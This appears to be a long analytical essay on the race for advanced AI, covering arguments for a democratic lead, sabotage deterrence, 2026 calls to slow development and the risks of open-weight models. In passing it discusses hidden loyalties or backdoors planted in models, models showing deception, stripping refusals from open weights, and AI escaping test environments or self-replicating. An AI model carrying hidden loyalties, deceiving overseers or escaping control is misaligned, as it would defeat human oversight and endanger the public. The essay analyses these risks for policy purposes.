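The argument is much stronger for control than for misuse. Buyers will pay for an obedient agent because they suffer if it disobeys. But if a model helps a stranger make a virus, the harm falls on people who didn't buy the model, and refusals may only annoy the customer. Competition could therefore produce obedient models that will help with almost anything. An army would want roughly that kind of model, but it would leave the public exposed to misuse.

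China's record suggests that a country can regulate AI without ruining its chances in the race. Chinese companies had to delay their chatbots in 2023 and still have to pass the regulator's checks, yet their best models are only months behind the American ones. Restrictions on China's access to American chips probably explain part of that gap. China has combined strict rules with fast growth before, in aviation.

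The chatbot case is only a partial test, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have gone without the rules. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. The delay in 2023 applied to all Chinese companies at once, so none fell behind the others because of it, and OpenAI, which was ahead of them, did not offer ChatGPT in China.

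## Is it safer if democracies get there first?

A democratic lead would make advanced AI safer if the leading countries slowed down at the dangerous moment and whoever controlled the winning system still had to answer to voters. Neither is certain. Developers have mostly accepted delays of only weeks for safety, and elections may not restrain a leader who can use AI in place of soldiers and officials.

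### Three kinds of democratic development

"Democratic" development can mean that a company builds the system in a democracy, the public helps decide how the system behaves, or several states run the project together. Most arguments for a democratic lead support only the first of these. OpenAI and Anthropic work in a country where voters can replace the government, courts can overrule the army, and newspapers can report an accident. But no voter has chosen what their models refuse to do or how soon the companies start training the next ones.

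In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias. Public input is worth seeking because a technology that affects everyone should reflect more than its makers' opinions, a reason that has nothing to do with beating China. The participants had no say in whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model.

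A joint project would take that decision away from companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international body that would develop advanced AI while everyone else observed a moratorium. A common model for such projects is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the council. States that build together don't race each other, and no president or chief executive could direct the system alone. But a consortium of only democracies would still be racing China, and if China joined, the lead would no longer belong to democracies alone. Either kind of consortium would also have staff from many countries, any of whom might leak the weights.

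### The argument for a lead

The case for getting there first has four premises:

1. No worldwide ban on advanced AI would hold, so somebody will build it.
2. The first state to have it will gain great power over the others, perhaps permanently.
3. A democracy would use that power better than a dictatorship.
4. A state that is well ahead can afford to slow down for safety, and will do so.

If all four are true, democracies should try to reach advanced AI first and by a wide margin.

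John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made an early version of the argument against a ban in his 2010 article *Accelerating AI*. He argued that AI would be so useful in war that some states would keep developing it even after signing a ban, and that inspectors would struggle to find them. A ban would therefore put the states that obeyed it at a disadvantage. McGinnis concluded that the American government should fund research into "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not harm people, and leave the field largely unregulated. His argument supports funding safety research, which doesn't require a race. His concern about inspectors is also slightly weaker now, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are harder to hide.

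In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its remaining rivals would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete. He thought even a temporary advantage might be enough to start this process.

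Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the safety argument for a democratic lead most explicitly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research and make many years of progress in about one, which could turn a lead of months into a decisive military advantage. Developers would face their hardest safety problems during that year. A country one or two years ahead could use part of its lead to solve them, while a country two months ahead would have to keep going. He therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their model weights much more carefully, because a rival who stole them would immediately eliminate the lead.

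A democracy would probably use the power better for its own citizens than an authoritarian state would. It is less certain that everyone else would be better off, because a farmer in Indonesia has no vote in Washington or Beijing. Under Amodei's plan, the coalition would decide who shared the benefits and on what terms. A free press and an opposition party make it harder to abuse foreigners in secret, but voters have sometimes supported wars that did them great harm.

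### Would the winner control what it had built?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei directly in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control systems much smarter than people, so neither side can win a race to build them. A system that escaped its developer's control would be just as dangerous if the developer were American. Being ahead might even be worse, because the disaster would come sooner. Tegmark wanted each country to bar its own developers from building such systems until they could show they could control them. A government would have a selfish reason to do this even if its rival did not, and its companies could still sell narrower AI tools.

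A supporter of Aschenbrenner can reply that the unsolved problem of control is what makes a lead valuable, because a lead gives researchers time to work on it. The disagreement is then about whether that work would take longer than the lead lasts. Nobody has a good estimate, which is a serious problem for a plan that cannot be reversed once the system exists.

Amodei no longer describes the strategy as a simple race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence. His doubt seems reasonable,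 since safeguards that work on a system people can understand and switch off may not work on one they can't.

### How much power would the winner have?

The danger of a Chinese lead in AI depends on what it would let China do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei never shows how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, minerals, engineers and alliances also matter in war. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant.

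Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with advanced AI couldn't safely attack a nuclear power. It would have to destroy every missile and submarine on the first attempt, using a plan it could never test in the real world. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

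If Fearon is right, the country that comes second will survive, and there is less reason to take great risks to come first. He worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves. But a dictatorship could do great harm with advanced AI without defeating America's nuclear forces. It could watch its own citizens so closely that they could never organise against it, and sell the same surveillance system to other governments.

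Some analysts also doubt that China is in this race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing superintelligence, and that the story of a race came mainly from the United States. Chinese scholars describe their country's policy similarly. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts America's pursuit of a breakthrough with China's "AI plus" policy, which favours specialised systems with practical returns. Rebecca Arcesati, in her introduction to the essay, agrees that China's leadership has so far seemed to prefer this approach.

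Di Dongsheng still wants China to compete hard. He urges Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI while the market is forming. In this race for customers and influence, being a few months behind matters less, and a cheap model may beat a better one. The United States could slow its most dangerous research without losing that race, provided China kept to the same priorities.

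But it might not. American officials have already talked about the other kind of race. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to get to AGI first. A Chinese leader who took this seriously could order a similar programme, perhaps secretly. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is therefore a good reason not to start a race, but a weaker guide to what China would do if the United States started one.

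### What if the rival attacks first?

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, which treats cooperation as a problem of trust, also uses the premise about power against the people who rely on it. The more power an AI system is expected to give a country, the more dangerous it is for that country to be seen getting close to building it. If Chinese leaders believed that an American laboratory was months away from a system that would let the United States dominate China for good, they would have strong reason to stop the project, by force if necessary.

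Leaders may act on this fear even if Fearon is right about the weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that believing a first strike is coming can cause a war whether or not the strike is possible. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so both sides might expect to win. A weaker nuclear power might also hand launch decisions to AI because it fears losing its weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating retaliation.

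Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think this fear could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state sabotages any rival that bids for AI dominance. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. A state might first spy on the rival's project, then secretly disrupt its training runs through cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. They argue that states would be deterred from bidding because they all know this. The three want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities.

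Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states could not reliably tell when a rival had crossed the line, and that sabotage might only delay the rival. A training run that produces superintelligence may look much like the one before it, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A company whose run is ruined can restore a backup and start again.

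Mueller describes three ways states can discourage attacks on their AI projects. They can harden and hide the projects, which makes an attack less likely to succeed and weakens the threat of one. They can threaten to retaliate, but a victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish. They can also reassure the rival, for example by sharing technology, so that it has less reason to attack. The United States would find this hard to combine with a policy of keeping China as far behind as possible.

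The threat of sabotage seems more useful as a prediction of what a frightened rival might do than as a plan for stability. If the threat did work, it would stop the United States as well as China, so the democratic lead that Amodei and Aschenbrenner wanted would never be decisive.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection that carries her name, disagrees with most critics of racing. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before advanced AI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's abilities, and that a quicker and more open race would shorten that period. Her argument depends heavily on openness, but a government that thinks it is in a decisive race will probably publish less. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, also warns that fierce competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

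### A coup inside a democracy

A democratic lead protects people from dictatorship only if the leading country remains a democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group could seize power if AI systems replaced the soldiers, police officers and officials who might refuse to help.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order AI systems that obey him personally, perhaps on the grounds that the army needs a single chain of command. Someone inside a company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on while helping to build its successors. By the time the army bought the system, the person who planted the loyalty might be the only one who knew about it. Finally, a few people could get exclusive access to a model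 that was much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, and use it to plan a takeover.

A long lead makes exclusive access more dangerous, because nobody outside the project has comparable AI. Some of the measures that would help a country win also add to the danger. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take over the most advanced AI work and run it as a national project. That might protect the model weights from spies and end the race between American companies, but it would also leave fewer people in a position to notice a plot or refuse to help.

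To protect against a coup, Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with one, let independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and give several parts of government, rather than one office, access to the most capable systems. Some people propose releasing models openly as a stronger check on power. The refusal training would be hard to reconcile with what the Pentagon wants, because the two uses that Anthropic would not allow, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, are close to what a coup would need.

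*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman named two major risks: that humans lose control of AI, and that one person or company gets too much power. A regulator with authority to shut down models could become a danger too. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, criticised Amodei for spending pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would have that authority, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The government published no evidence in the dispute over the June suspension of Anthropic's models, which gives his complaint some force. But leaving shutdown decisions to a company's chief executive doesn't solve the problem, because voters can't remove him.

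### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei moved from speed towards caution during 2026. In January he wrote that democracies must move fast to stay ahead of autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, Semafor reported. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were much too slow for AI. By September he wanted the companies to slow down, and his essay linked to an open letter by employees of frontier laboratories that was also called "Pacing the Frontier".

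In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress much faster since about that summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could use a lasting network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

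He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, so time spent studying them would be useful. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, and check both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He admitted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far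 as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei's November essay, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, a site that mocks his plan. If democracies slowed down for a year or two, they would therefore use up the whole lead and probably fall behind, unless they lengthened the lead or China slowed down too.

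To lengthen the lead, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). This is the same policy as the 2024 coalition's, but the time gained would go to safety research as well as military superiority.

Other lab heads quickly agreed. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman said, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. Endorsing the essay committed them to very little. The promise about evaluators matters more, because evaluators working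 inside a company can find out whether it keeps its other promises.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf argued that Amodei should not set the pace. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the leading company by locking in its lead. That is a good reason to have a government set the limits, but the limits may still be necessary, and Amodei also asked for laws.

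President Trump called efforts to have his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Beijing objected to the CEO's essay for almost the opposite reason. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

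The Global Times is a propaganda outlet, but its complaint has some substance. Amodei wanted China to help slow AI down while the United States kept China from catching up. A Chinese leader who agreed would be accepting permanent second place in return for a safer race. The offer might still appeal to a government that was already behind and afraid of losing control, but Amodei's language made it harder to accept. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cited research in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The research concerned ordinary citizens, so it may not apply to the officials who would negotiate.

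### Has any laboratory spent its lead on safety?

Developers have given up time for safety, most clearly before the present race began. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic passed up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot and probably delayed the commercial race by a few months, but the race began as soon as another American company released a product.

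OpenAI said in March 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors, so this case fits Aschenbrenner's argument better than any since. But some of that work also made the model a better product, and OpenAI could train other models during those six months.

The pauses at both companies in the summer and autumn of 2026 are less clear examples, because they followed accidents that the companies had to deal with. Anthropic's delay in November was different in that no security incident had prompted it, Amodei said, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. To improve security and alignment, the company moved the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, from November to January.

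Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of Amodei's estimate of the lead over China. It is a much larger share of any lead over Google or OpenAI, which he puts at a few months at most. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it gave up almost half of that lead. The actual loss could be smaller, because a company that starts training late can still finish nearly on time if it has more chips or better methods by then.

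Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research on its successors, except for safety work. This gives people time to examine the model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as his own company's. A company has a good excuse for the shorter wait, since waiting longer on its own would delay its research while its competitors carried on.

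Accounts differ on how many people Anthropic has moved to safety work. La Nación reports that more than 100 employees had already changed teams, while Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says that dozens had moved and more than 100 would follow. The company also says it fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. These fixes may do a great deal to protect the lead by making it harder for a rival to steal the weights, but the count doesn't indicate how serious the problems were.

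Diario TI also reports that Amodei called the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, and that the company has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes hasn't. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which is one reason to agree with him.

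As far as is publicly known, no laboratory has yet given up so much of its lead that a rival overtook it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so Anthropic's closest competitors did not wait. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January. Extending it while Google was catching up would be much better evidence that a leading company will give up some of its lead for safety than a delay that put little of that lead at risk.

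## Does open-source development act as a safeguard?

Open-source development protects against some dangers of the race for advanced AI and makes others worse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can switch the model off or keep it to itself, but nobody can take it back from a criminal who has removed its safeguards either. Supporters of openness claim several benefits, some with much better evidence than others.

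### Can one state monopolise it?

The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models is good evidence that open weights protect users from foreign governments. A hospital in Brazil that relied on Claude Fable 5 would have lost access because of an order from Washington that had nothing to do with the hospital. The order would not have affected a model that the hospital had downloaded and was running on its own machines. UK AISI lists this dependability and the privacy of users' data among the benefits of open weights.

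But publishing a model's weights prevents a monopoly only on that model. A state that keeps a much better model secret still has its advantage, while everyone else has the previous generation. Access to those older models would give some protection against the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe, because the plotters' opponents would at least have capable AI of their own. However, Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to operate at full capacity, so a small opposition party might have the weights but be unable to use them.

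Openness has also made users dependent on a new group of suppliers, Chinese AI developers. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. They see no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open releases. If the releases stopped, users would keep the models they had and gradually fall behind, which is still better than losing access all at once.

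The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing source code and scientific results could bring competitors closer together just as advanced AI arrives. The leader might then be unable to use any safety method that took time. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, if the gap between two bitter rivals shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. Bostrom was more favourable to sharing safety methods, which helps a rival to be careful without helping it to catch up.

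How much a release tightens the race depends on who publishes it. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, it would give away most of its lead. When Z.ai publishes a model that is months behind, OpenAI's lead over Google or Anthropic stays about the same. Companies further back benefit most, though the leaders can also learn from the technical papers that come with these models. Chinese releases have therefore probably done less to tighten the race at the front than Bostrom's argument suggests.

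### Can outsiders inspect and repair it?

Open-source programs are often safer because outsiders read the code and submit corrections. This works less well for AI because a large model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data and code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch.

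Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and published the results, some of them unflattering. UK AISI says that some kinds of safety research need access to the weights. Such access matters most if people suspect that a developer has hidden something in its model, such as a loyalty or a backdoor, because the developer of a closed model decides who may look inside.

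The weaker half of the claim that open-source development acts as a safeguard is that flaws get repaired. China's third safety framework points out that the developer of an open model can't repair every copy. A criminal also has good reason to keep using a faulty copy.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 intrusion into its systems by American agents. An open model suits such work because the records of a break-in contain attack code and company secrets, and a company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send them to anyone. GLM-5.2's weak safeguards may even have helped, because a model that refuses to discuss an exploit is useless to someone trying to find out what the exploit did.

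Open models are also cheap. UK AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). At those prices, a small charity could afford to check its own network for security holes, but a gang could also afford to search thousands of other people's networks for them.

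Whether open models help attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find. A bank may fix one within days, but a clinic with an old scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports may never fix it. This favors giving defenders a new model before publishing its weights. Defenders' ability to fix flaws is a poor argument for openness in biology, because no software update can protect people from a new virus. Society can prepare in other ways, such as screening synthetic DNA orders more strictly, but that takes much longer than downloading a model.

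### Removing the censorship and removing the safeguards

Users of open weights can undo a government's content control. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid and published the result as R1 1776.

Fine-tuning an open model to remove censorship helps someone in Nairobi who wants a cheap model and an accurate answer about Tiananmen Square, but it does less for people in China. Webster describes Chinese cyberspace as so closely monitored, with several layers of identity checks, that anyone who tried to reach many people with forbidden material could probably be traced, with or without AI. Fine-tuning is also better at removing an obvious refusal than a subtle slant, because somebody has to notice the slant first.

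But the technique that removes a model's political restrictions, so that it will discuss a massacre, can also remove its weapons restrictions, so that it will discuss nerve agents. Anyone who has the weights can choose either use, so supporters of openness can't welcome one and treat the other as impossible.

Removing a model's safeguards takes little money or skill. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated the computing cost at a few thousand dollars, but most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to pay even that, because they can download one that a skilled person has already altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, copies from which somebody has deliberately removed the refusals.

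Safeguards can also disappear by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to show the change. A company that adapts an open model to answer questions about insurance might therefore put a less safe model on its website without knowing it.

Researchers are trying to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training aims to make it hard for later training to restore dangerous behaviour. Critics say such methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker. Özcan and colleagues accept that all the methods have problems but think it is far too early to give up on them. For now, the most promising approach is probably to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their experiment. This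 suits biology better than hacking, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

A developer can at least find out how dangerous its model would be without safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available, and released gpt-oss. Other people then made hundreds of "abliterated" versions, which are modified to stop the model from refusing requests. Within weeks of OpenAI's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

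Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's test, though good, compares each model with a baseline that rises as new models are released. Suppose every new open model is 5% more dangerous than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, yet after ten releases the danger has grown by more than 60%. A fixed limit would prevent this, but someone would have to set it for all developers, and no common standard exists.

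Hostile states can use open models too, and armies have already done so. How much a state gains depends on what it could have built itself. An American open model makes little difference to China, which has good models of its own. An open model from either country could matter much more to North Korea, which otherwise has to use closed services under false names and risk losing its accounts.

### How far behind are open models?

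The gap between open and closed models determines how long a closed developer's safeguards protect anyone. If the best closed models refuse to help with an attack, the refusal matters only until an open model is capable of helping, because the attacker can then switch to it. UK AISI compared two open models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, its simulated network attack.

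| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | None; did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

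In UK AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months, so it has narrowed. The institute treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the general gap at about four months. In 2024 it found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. CAISI estimates a lag of about eight months for the Chinese frontier. These groups use different tests, so the fall over time in UK AISI's and Epoch's own estimates is more informative than the differences between groups.

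A gap measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict when an open model will match the April models, and Kimi K3 was still far behind them in July. Defenders may have more than seven months this time, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

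### How much do Chinese developers copy?

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes the difference between open and closed models less clear. A company can keep its weights secret, but its model still exposes its abilities whenever it answers a customer. Anyone who copies those abilities can also remove any refusals from the answers before training on them.

People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The answer affects how much an American slowdown would also slow China, and how much the American lead would grow with better protection against copying.

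Kimi K3's weakness at advanced hacking is some evidence for copying, but Moonshot might also have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming. Cheung and Wang report that in blind tests by developers, K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for building website interfaces. Copying alone is unlikely to explain how K3 beat every model it could have copied.

Meinhardt and colleagues also credit Chinese developers with advances in efficiency. Many of their models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model runs for each question. DeepSeek developed a particularly effective version of this existing design. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers time and money, but no public evidence shows how many months of the gap it accounts for.

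### Why China publishes and America sells

Chinese developers publish their models largely because they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of customers while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines.

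Openness also helps Chinese companies win foreigners' trust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (now Z.ai), said the company would not get into the American market without it because "people just don't accept your API", meaning a service that runs on the company's computers. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but reversed course after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. Li said a company needs to expand the market before taking a share of it.

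The Chinese government has its own reasons to favor open-weight models. When developers publish weights, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the models, which makes it easier to do without Nvidia. Government offices and banks can run the models offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off. Cheung and Wang add that the US government has no legal tool for restricting weights that are already public.

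The leading American companies, by contrast, have the chips to serve customers and the customers to pay for them, so publishing the weights would mean giving away the product. They also argue that a closed model is safer because they can monitor its use and withdraw it. This is true, but it also suits their commercial interests, and it is hard to tell how much each motive counts. OpenAI published gpt-oss but kept its best models closed. By December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss on a popular leaderboard.

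The division is not fixed. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. In 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of its strongest Qwen 3.6 model. Webster thinks this was most likely a business decision, since Alibaba has a large cloud business. Alibaba published the weights of the next generation, Qwen 3.8, but asked other companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. If Chinese developers get more chips and more paying customers, some may close their best models without any order from Beijing.

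### What might change Beijing's mind?

In August 2026, Webster considered four reasons why the Chinese government might restrict open releases. He thinks the most familiar one, that dissidents could use open models to organise a revolt, is unlikely to prompt restrictions. The party already controls the platforms on which a revolt would have to spread, and developers train some political limits into the weights.

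Webster finds it entirely possible that Beijing will act out of fear of hacking. A published model that could find software flaws as well as Mythos does would be available to anyone who wanted to attack Chinese power stations. But China was vulnerable to foreign intelligence services before such models existed. An attacker also needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, and anyone who has both may not need a Chinese model. A senior engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few actors have enough computing power to threaten China with an open model, and that the United States, which does, has better models of its own.

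The danger of engineered diseases might also change the government's mind, especially if a laboratory showed that a model could help make one. Even then, instead of banning open releases, officials could require developers to filter their training data or strengthen their models' refusals. They might decide that this was enough, though stronger refusals alone would not be enough.

Webster's last hypothesis is that being behind gives China advance warning. If advanced models do something unexpected and terrible, American developers will probably see it first, and Beijing will have some months to stop its own companies from publishing a similar model. The attack on Hugging Face was a mild test of this. It did not stop Moonshot from uploading K3's full weights on 27 July, two weeks after the attack and a day ahead of schedule, although it may have influenced what the government did in the autumn.

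Chinese scholars had already proposed limits. Huang Li, whose research is state-funded, wants a list of models whose weights developers may not publish, including any that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In May, at a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a version of the tiered scheme with export controls on frontier technology. The Ministry of Commerce also called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

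### The October export-control draft

On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls, 23 of them in AI. A company could not export a prohibited technology at all and would need a licence for a restricted one. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a large model's core technology, including its weights, would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

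1. Its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The first threshold is the same as California's, but no Chinese model released by 20 October would have reached it. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The size test suits China better because a mixture-of-experts model can be very large without needing as much computing power to train, but a developer could avoid it by making the next model slightly smaller.

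The top-ten test is the vaguest because the draft does not name a ranking. "Top ten" could refer to overall performance, customer use, training efficiency or even safety, so under a literal reading a model could need a licence because it was one of the ten safest in the world.

For example, Colville could not say whether DeepInfer would need a licence. DeepSeek published this system, which helps models run more efficiently, four days after the announcement. DeepInfer is not a model, but the draft also covers such software when it belongs to a leading model, and DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that was then first on a list of the most used.

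The prohibited items are closer to what safety researchers worry about. The ban on hacking tools would cover AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds. Colville also lists escaping from test environments and self-replication in this category. AI that helps find software flaws would be restricted instead of prohibited, presumably because defenders need it. The summaries by Akin and Colville mention no AI item on biological or chemical weapons, although the biomedical part of the draft would ban the export of methods for genetically enhancing dangerous microbes.

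How a company takes a restricted model abroad would matter as much as what the model can do.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it to foreigners through an app or API | Outside the controls |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | May get an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | May get an automatic licence |
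| Has already published the weights | Exempt |

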